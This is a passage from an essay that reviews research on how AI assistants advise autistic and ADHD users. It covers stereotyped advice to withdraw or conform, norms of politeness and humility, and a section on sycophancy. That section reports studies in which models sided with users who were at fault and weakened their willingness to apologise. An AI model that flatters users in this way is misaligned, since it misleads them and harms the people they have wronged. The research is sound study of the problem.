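Advice to decline invitations became about 2.4 times as common, averaged over the six models. Advice on other dilemmas hardly changed, and the gaps were 0.06 or less in those about honesty, meanness and low intelligence. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average gap across all 12 stereotypes, at 0.25, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, at 0.10.

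Stereotypes explain only part of this. If a model treated "autistic" as a synonym for "introverted", autism and introversion should change its advice most in the same dilemmas. The correlation was 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Haiku in the dilemmas about invitations, but averaged over all the stereotypes it ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 across models. In the dilemmas about dates and confrontations, the models became more cautious without closely following the stereotype. Wohn and colleagues suspect that the models were also pathologising autism, or telling autistic users what they supposedly wanted to hear, which would be an odd kind of sycophancy because it is based on a stereotype rather than on anything the user had said.

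The percentages don't predict what an autistic user would hear today. The tested models are old, and the researchers made them pick one of two options, but a real assistant could suggest going for an hour and leaving before the noise gets too much. AI models also wrote the final dilemmas, and real users usually tell an assistant more about themselves than a label.

### Protective or infantilising

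Caleb Wohn, who is autistic, showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults aged 22 to 65, who disagreed sharply about them. One was furious at an answer that discouraged the user from asking someone out, and thought such advice could do real damage. Another felt the answer made sense in that situation. A third appreciated the caution because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A fourth said this kind of advice keeps a person safe, but "It's not helping you be you." Some found the cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

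Both reactions can be right, because advice that helps on one evening can be harmful if the user follows it regularly. A user who goes home after an exhausting day loses little and may avoid feeling ill all weekend. But if her assistant recommends going home three times out of four, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and she usually follows the advice, her colleagues may stop inviting her.

The interviews also show why a user might not notice if a model treats autistic users unfairly. One participant assumed from a chart of the results that the model's reasoning was condescending. After reading the model's explanation, which was about the autistic person's comfort, the participant decided that impression was too negative. But a considerate explanation for one answer doesn't show that the model treats autistic users fairly, and users at home see the answer and explanation without the chart.

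Participants liked some effects of disclosure, especially more specific advice, but some found the tone colder, and one asked whether this was an advice column for Spock, the unemotional *Star Trek* character. Most would still tell an assistant that they were autistic when asking for relationship advice. One suggested asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure, and comparing the answers. This is a good way to spot the bias if the assistant doesn't already know from earlier chats that the user is autistic. But the researchers chose the examples by hand, so the interviews show how people react to such answers but not how often they would get them.

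### How models portray and rewrite autistic people

Stories and rewritten text can also show what a model associates with autism. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simulate 120 afternoons in which four college students worked on a group assignment. One student in each simulation was autistic, and the researchers rotated this role among the four. After each conversation, they questioned the two students who had taken part. Because the same model wrote every character, the answers show how the model portrays autism, not anyone's experience.

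The non-autistic students reported difficulties after 58% of their conversations with the autistic student and 43% of those with each other. They said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism 77% of the time. The autistic students seemed not to notice, rating how differently the others had treated them at only 2.2 out of 10. The autistic students also said that having a non-autistic partner had caused them difficulties 76% of the time, while non-autistic students blamed autism 35% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent, struggling without other people's patience and grateful when they get it.

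Much of what the non-autistic students did was sensible, such as giving clear instructions and keeping the work organised. People who want both sides to adjust ask the same of managers. However, the help nearly always went from the non-autistic students to the autistic ones. If the employee's manager asked a model that produces such portrayals how to work with her, he might get good advice about clarity but also the impression that she can't cope without him. The questions may have encouraged this portrayal, since several were explicitly about whether autism had caused difficulties or different treatment. Describing a fictional student is also a different task from advising a real one.

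In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rewrite Reddit sentences while keeping their meaning, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. The sentences came from a collection for studying hostile language about autism, so not all of them were written by autistic people. The models were small and anyone can download them, and the main comparison used only seven.

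The versions in the autistic voice kept slightly fewer of the original words, by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two voices preserved the meaning equally well. Rizvi and colleagues put more weight on outright failures. One model, Mistral NeMo, returned an empty heading instead of a sentence in the autistic voice but wrote a normal paraphrase in the neurotypical one. Yet they also report that this model's two versions were very similar, which is hard to reconcile with one of them being empty.

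In both voices, the rewritten sentences were more positive than the originals by about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, though nobody had asked the models to make them nicer. Many of the originals were hostile and so had more room to improve, but an ordinary blunt email might change in the same way. Some of the ChatGPT users Ma and colleagues studied already felt that rewording had become a form of masking.

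The models also misread some autistic people's remarks. In one sentence, the writer says that their mother made them laugh with a story, and mentions that she still denies their autism. Two autistic readers recognised this as a family anecdote, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged it as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). The comparison covered only 15 sentences, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

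### Newer models and ADHD

Two audits from November 2026 include much more recent models, though neither tests social advice to autistic users. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm disabled" or "I'm an immigrant" to social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts, to test whether models would attribute the distress to that identity when the writer hadn't. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of the six models tested, did so for marginalised identities in 4.6% of its answers to one set of posts and 8.7% to another, compared with at most 0.5% for majority identities such as White or straight. In one example, a model's reference to "financial worries" became "your immigration status" once the identity was added.

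The audit doesn't include autism or ADHD, and its averages are raised considerably by the results for immigrants, for whom Gemini's figure reached 34% in one set of posts. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about autistic users. But they show that a recent model can still treat a disclosed identity as the explanation for someone's troubles. If the employee said she was autistic and that her colleagues had stopped inviting her to lunch, a model that did this might attribute her loneliness to her autism without asking how her colleagues behave.

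In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 19 mental health cases, among them autism and adult ADHD. They described each case in the words of a clinician, a relative or the patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to relatives and patients. Answers to patients also contained less information. When the researchers simply asked for a recommendation for binge-eating disorder, 92% of answers to clinicians mentioned the only drug approved for it in the United States, compared with 18% of answers to patients.

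This difference arises partly because the clinicians' versions always named the diagnosis, while the patients' versions often didn't. The audit shows that recent models still adapt their advice to who seems to be asking. But it measured treatment recommendations, not social advice, so it doesn't show whether the models still steer autistic users away from parties and dates.

ADHD has had even less attention. Wohn and colleagues tested only autism, and although NDBench has an ADHD profile, Gupta and Buryi report the results for all four profiles together. Stereotypes of people with ADHD differ from those of autistic people, so the advice might go wrong in a different way. For example, a model that reproduced the stereotype that people with ADHD are careless or unreliable might advise someone to turn down a promotion with many deadlines. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by using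 Wohn and colleagues' method with new dilemmas.

### Advice to blend in and advice to stay away

Together, these studies suggest that autistic users who don't disclose their neurotype mainly risk being coached to conform. Disclosure seems to add a risk of being advised to withdraw, without removing the pressure to conform. In NDBench, the profile left conformity coaching almost unchanged, and in Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave neurotypical advice less often after a disclosure but still gave it. One person Wohn interviewed noticed examples in which the model praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in.

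This pattern is tentative because the evidence for its two halves comes from different models and questions. No study here measured both kinds of advice in the same answers.

Suppose the employee asks whether to go to her team's drinks after a teammate called her abrasive. A model might suggest topics for small talk and remind her to smile if she doesn't mention autism, but tell her it's fine to skip the evening if she does. Both answers could be useful, but neither requires anything of her colleagues, since she either behaves as they do or stays away. She could also go and talk in her usual way, or tell one friendly colleague beforehand that she tends to be blunt.

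### How training could produce both

One possible explanation is that developers train models on the majority's preferences. None of these studies tested this by comparing models trained in different ways.

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. Developers then adjust it using people's judgements, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the second model predicts raters will prefer.

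Suppose a hypothetical group of 85 neurotypical and 15 neurodivergent raters compares a blunt email with a softened one. If 80% of the neurotypical raters and 30% of the neurodivergent raters prefer the softened email, it wins with 68 + 4.5 = 72.5% of the votes. If training simply favours the winner, the assistant would teach masking even if nobody intended it to, because it would soften everyone's emails, including those of people who would have chosen the blunt version.

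Ratings could teach the model to answer differently when a user says that she is autistic. But few rated examples are likely to include such a statement, and most raters would still be neurotypical. They may prefer whatever seems kind to the autistic person they imagine, such as advice to rest. Training a model to avoid harm could have a similar effect, because advice to stay home rarely looks harmful. On this account, the majority's taste in manners shapes the advice to users who say nothing about themselves, while those who disclose their autism get advice shaped by the majority's ideas about it.

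Rizvi and colleagues also blame training on majority preferences, and argue that the failures they found depend on how developers trained a model rather than on its size. Their evidence is weak. The models came from different developers and differed in much more than this stage of training, and each type of failure appeared in only one or two of them. The researchers also told the models to save the results in a spreadsheet, and acknowledge that this may have caused some of the odd output.

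Some of the bias probably comes from the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. Wohn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Brandsen and others, which found that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language models, link autism with danger and obsessiveness. Some conformity coaching may not involve bias at all, because some users ask how to act more normal. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare a model's advice before and after it learns from ratings, or train one copy on autistic people's ratings and another on non-autistic people's.

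Instructions seem to reduce the bias, wherever it comes from. In NDBench, explicit instructions cut conformity coaching by more than a third. In Goel and colleagues' audit, guidelines written with a clinician reduced the share of answers that blamed distress on a marginalised identity from 1.9% to 0.3% in one set of posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% in the other. Rizvi and colleagues say better prompts can't close the gap they found, but they asked models to imitate autistic people, not advise them.

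Such instructions can also suppress useful advice. The guidelines made the models less likely to mention the writer's identity, even where it might have been relevant, and NDBench's ban on conformity advice would frustrate someone who wants to blend in at a job interview. The employee could write her own instruction instead: "Tell me how people are likely to take this, and don't assume that I want to blend in or stay away." The studies didn't test this wording, but it is meant to get her the information while leaving the choice of aim to her.

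## Humility, tone and friction: which norms bind everyone

If an assistant tells the employee how people are likely to take her words, it also has to work out which reactions are fair. One colleague may dislike her one-line emails, and another may be upset because she mocked his work in front of a client. Either complaint could lead the manager to call her abrasive. But only the emails break a norm we could reasonably call neurotypical, since mockery hurts autistic people too.

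### Moral norms, coordination and display

The norms an assistant might teach fall into roughly three kinds. Moral norms protect people's welfare, rights and dignity. For example, they require the employee to admit her errors, credit other people's work and not demean anyone. Coordination norms, such as taking turns to speak or warning others of a delay, help people do things together. Display norms cover how people show respect or warmth, for example through eye contact, small talk, self-deprecation and softeners such as "I think".

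In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel drew a simpler distinction, between morality and convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that he and his collaborators described misdeeds to children and asked whether each would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, or in another place or time. By age four, most children thought hitting someone was wrong regardless of the rules, usually because it hurts. They thought breaches such as wearing pyjamas to school were wrong only where a rule forbade them.

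The same questions apply in an office. If the manager announced that nobody had to say good morning, skipping it would soon stop seeming rude. Being ridiculed for a mistake would still hurt, even if the manager allowed it.

Turiel counts speaking without raising a hand as a breach of convention, so he would group coordination norms with display norms. But breaking them affects other people differently. A team can choose between raising hands and waiting for a pause, but once it has chosen, someone who ignores the system takes up time that others were counting on. Skipping small talk usually harms nobody unless they read something into it.

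Autistic people mostly draw the line between morality and convention where others do. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* describes the ability to make this distinction as largely intact in autistic children and adults, though they tend to judge accidental harm more harshly. According to *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, autistic people justify their answers less well and don't rate moral violations as more serious than disgusting but harmless acts, such as drinking soup from the bowl at a dinner party. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* found that autistic and neurotypical children judged moral transgressions similarly, but autistic children more often wanted to punish minor ones.

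An assistant therefore has little reason to tell an autistic adult that humiliating people is wrong. Pointing out that a particular remark was humiliating may be more useful, because these studies mostly use simple cases with an obvious victim, and a tense meeting is harder to read.

### Why people soften what they say

Norms of display can look like decoration, but the best-known theory of politeness gives them a purpose. In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argue that everyone has "face", meaning that they want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. Corrections, requests and refusals threaten face, and people soften them according to the size of the threat:

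weight of the threat = social distance + the listener's power over the speaker + how serious the act is in that culture

By this formula, the employee should soften a correction to her manager more than one to a close colleague. The manager should need to soften least when he writes to her, yet he is the one who hints. If Brown and Levinson are right about the purpose of softening, "I think row 14 may be off" reassures the reader that the correction isn't an attack. The employee may care just as much about the reader's feelings even if she doesn't use such phrases.

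The last term in the formula varies widely. In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989), Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper compared how people make requests and found that, of the groups they studied, Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct and Australian English speakers the least. An email that seems abrasive in Sydney might seem normal in Buenos Aires, whatever the writer's neurotype.

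Expectations also depend on who is speaking. In *The Abrasiveness Trap* (2014), the linguist Kieran Snyder analysed performance reviews sent to her by people working in technology. Negative comments about personality appeared in 71 of the 94 critical reviews of women and 2 of the 83 critical reviews of men. People chose to send their reviews, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the gap is very large. The effect of gender also depends on race. In a 2012 experiment, Robert Livingston, Ashleigh Rosette and Ella Washington found that people rated White women and Black men less favourably as leaders when they were dominant, but not Black women or White men.

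The employee may therefore be breaking a rule that her male colleagues don't have to follow. Before rewriting her emails, an assistant could suggest that she compare them with a few of theirs.

People also mistake body language for evidence of character. Many believe that liars fidget and avoid eye contact, and *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (Lim, Young and Brewer, 2021) examines how this could make honest autistic people seem dishonest. Some autistic people see the expected expressions themselves as dishonest. Contributors to *There is just too much going on there* resented pressure to put on "fake" ones, and one thought it ridiculous to walk around smiling at nothing in particular. But an assistant shouldn't assume that every autistic user is always frank. *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations* found no significant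 difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in their self-reported inclination to lie.

### Being humble and sounding modest

When the manager calls the employee arrogant, he may mean that she doesn't recognise when she could be wrong, or only that she doesn't sound modest. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) define humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. People who own their limitations believe they have them, admit them, care about them, and feel regret rather than hostility when the limitations come up. None of this requires a modest tone. Whitcomb and colleagues treat self-deprecation as a fault because it involves dwelling on one's limitations or underrating one's strengths.

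If the employee writes, "Row 14 is wrong. I checked it against the bank's rate. Row 9 was my mistake, and I've fixed it," they are being humble without sounding modest. A colleague who opens with "I'm probably being silly, but" and then dismisses every reply lacks humility, despite the modest opening. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a brilliant professor who has no interest in status but explains away his mistakes, and they conclude that he lacks humility too.

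One objection to this definition is that it seems to leave out qualities we expect of humble people, such as being respectful and not domineering. In *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, Baehr (2022) replies in part that some of these qualities express other virtues. On that view, the employee could be quick to admit her errors and still be unkind about other people's, and advice on humility wouldn't fix that. Humility doesn't require meekness either. In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018) found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about owning their limitations also tended to be more assertive.

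Some evidence suggests that autistic people are less overconfident than their manner may suggest. In *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, Hartman, Glassman and Hartman (2025) gave 53 autistic and 47 non-autistic adults six reasoning problems and asked how many they had got right. The autistic group overestimated its score by 0.75 problems on average, and the non-autistic group by 1.85. About two-thirds of that difference came from better answers rather than humbler estimates, because the autistic group solved more problems (3.4 against 2.7) and its estimate was only slightly lower (4.15 against 4.49). The test also used puzzles, not judgements about other people.

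An assistant can help with both by asking the employee how sure she is. If she hasn't checked the exchange rate, "I think" is accurate, and anyone should say it. If she has checked, she can leave it out without being less humble, and adding it may hurt her standing. Whitcomb and colleagues point out that a woman in a male-dominated profession may need to care about her status, and that caring about it doesn't make her less humble.

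### The employee called arrogant and abrasive

The manager's complaint could refer to very different things, and under all four views of the assistant's job, the assistant would advise her to ask him for examples first. Much of its advice after that would also be the same.

| What the manager may mean | Kind of problem | Advice that all four views share |
|---|---|---|
| In front of a client, she told a junior colleague that anyone could have spotted his mistake | Moral | Apologise to him, and raise errors privately in future |
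| She kept defending a figure after someone had shown that it was wrong | Moral, and a failure of humility | Admit it and correct the figure |
| She used up the time set aside for another team's update | Coordination | Agree on a time limit and a signal when it is up |
| She sends corrections without a greeting or softener | Display | Know how some readers take this |
| She has a flat voice and rarely smiles | Display | Know that he may be reading it as contempt |
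| He objects to emails from her that he would accept from a man | Unfair treatment | Keep examples and ask for the same standard |

The views differ mainly on the emails, the voice and the smile. About the emails, an assistant following each view might say:

| View | Advice |
|---|---|
| Teach the majority's norms | "Add a greeting and put the correction as a question. Your colleagues will probably take it better, and they are the people who comment on your work." |
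| Don't coach conformity | "Your emails are clear and don't insult anyone. You don't need to add warmth you don't feel. You could ask your manager to judge corrections by whether they are right." |
| Ask both sides to adjust | "Tell him you mean corrections as information, and ask him to quote any line that bothers him. You could say in the email when you aren't criticising the person." |
| Let the user set the aim | "I can make these warmer, or keep your style and remove anything that sounds personal. The warmer version will probably bring fewer complaints. Which would you prefer?" |

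Even an opponent of conformity coaching should want her to apologise to the junior colleague. She can take responsibility for the remark by saying "I'm sorry I said that in front of the client". If she says "I'm sorry I'm so blunt" instead, she is apologising for a trait, and it is unclear whether she knows what she did wrong.

### Interrupting in meetings

Suppose colleagues complain about a man with ADHD who interrupts so as not to lose his thought. They may mean that he disrupts their turn-taking, which is a coordination problem. If he mostly talks over one quiet colleague, or restates her ideas as his own, it is also a moral problem. Or his colleagues may simply dislike a lively style. The linguist Deborah Tannen found that some New Yorkers talk over each other to show interest, and that people from elsewhere can find this rude.

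An assistant following any of the four views would suggest that he write the thought down instead of saying it and, if he interrupts anyway, let the other person continue by saying, "Sorry, I cut you off. Go on." An assistant that taught the majority's norms might add a phrase for rejoining the discussion. One that opposed masking would tell him that he can doodle or pace if it helps him listen. If both sides adjusted, the chair could keep a list of who wants to speak, which might help the quiet colleague even more than him. An assistant that let him set the aim might find that he only wants to stop interrupting clients, and could help with that, but it should also tell him how the interruptions harm his colleagues.

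### Flattering a user who has hurt someone

An assistant that has learned to distrust the majority's norms can make the opposite mistake. If the employee doesn't mention the client and the junior colleague, it may tell her that her manager just can't handle directness. She would probably like this answer, but she would still owe the colleague an apology.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) examined how common such answers are and how they affect people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

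In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who read the endorsement were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in one experiment, and 21% less willing in the other. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system over eight turns. Those who used the sycophantic version were 10% less willing to make repairs and 25% more convinced that they were in the right. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement.

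The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. Nor did anyone know who was at fault in the real conflicts. The measure also needs careful interpretation with neurodivergent users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which used the same measure, lists "I should change certain aspects of myself so that this wouldn't happen again" as one of the measure's three statements. A lower score is worrying if the user has humiliated someone, but it may be an improvement if she has spent years apologising for her tone of voice.

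Warning users about sycophancy doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but had no reliable effect on whether they thought they were right or intended to make repairs.

Longer use may also change whom people turn to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI ended up almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, partly because it made them feel understood. Feeling understood could comfort an autistic person who rarely feels that way at work, but it could also give them a strong reason not to check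 the assistant's version of events with anyone else.

Flattery doesn't always make people more extreme, however. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings, and sycophantic advice still brought those with opposite leanings closer together. Users apparently allowed for some flattery and still learned from the advice. This is encouraging, but an assistant that has heard only one side of a quarrel may not have the information the user needs.

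Newer models are better at this, but not reliably. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking guidance and 25% of those about relationships. A common form was agreeing, on the user's word alone, that the other person was in the wrong. In a test on difficult conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash became more likely to accept the user's account and approve of the user's conduct as a conversation went on. The employee may therefore get a fairer answer if she starts a new chat or describes the meeting as her colleague would.

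Making a model harsher doesn't solve the problem either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong. Its method has the model describe how the other people in a conflict might see it, and those descriptions may reflect the model's stereotypes. If the model portrays them all as neurotypical, every blunt email will seem to have hurt someone.

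A better approach is to separate the judgement from how it is delivered. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite Reddit comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view while still telling them they were wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, and participants rated the new versions 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. But common measures of sycophancy scored them as more sycophantic, so a developer who relied on those measures might train a model to be cold.

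Hedging is one technique for sounding receptive, but it could hide the judgement from someone who takes words literally. An assistant could acknowledge the pressure the employee was under and state its judgement without hedging: "You were right about the figure, and the client was waiting. But saying anyone could have spotted it humiliated him."

### Who decides what counts as harm

An opponent of conformity coaching could object that the majority has drawn the line between morals and manners to suit itself. People feel hurt by blunt emails partly because they have learned to see contempt in them, and they can then call the hurt a moral matter. Yet they don't treat the hours an autistic colleague loses to a vague hint as a moral matter.

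Research on culture gives this objection some support. Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it a serious moral wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus believed eating fish would cause harm, by leading her to act in ways that would make her husband's spirit suffer. But in later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues, people also made moral judgements about acts they called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open. It also cautions that Turiel's test identifies which judgements people treat as moral, not which are correct, so a manager who is morally outraged by a lack of eye contact may be mistaken.

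The best reply is to ask whether the harm would remain if everyone understood what the speaker meant. Once a colleague learns that "Row 14 is wrong" was only information, he may have nothing left to complain about. The junior colleague still has a complaint, because the client thinks less of him even if the employee meant no harm. People still have to judge what counts as harm, but they can apply the same test to the majority. The manager's hint fails a version of it, because the employee missed the instruction even if he meant the hint kindly.

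Autistic people also draw much the same line when they make their own rules, as Autism Network International's limits on self-expression show.

Some cases remain difficult, such as when a colleague knows that the employee means no contempt but still dreads her emails. His dread gives her some reason to soften her emails to him, if she can do so easily. Her manager likewise has a reason to stop hinting, because the hints waste hours of her time.
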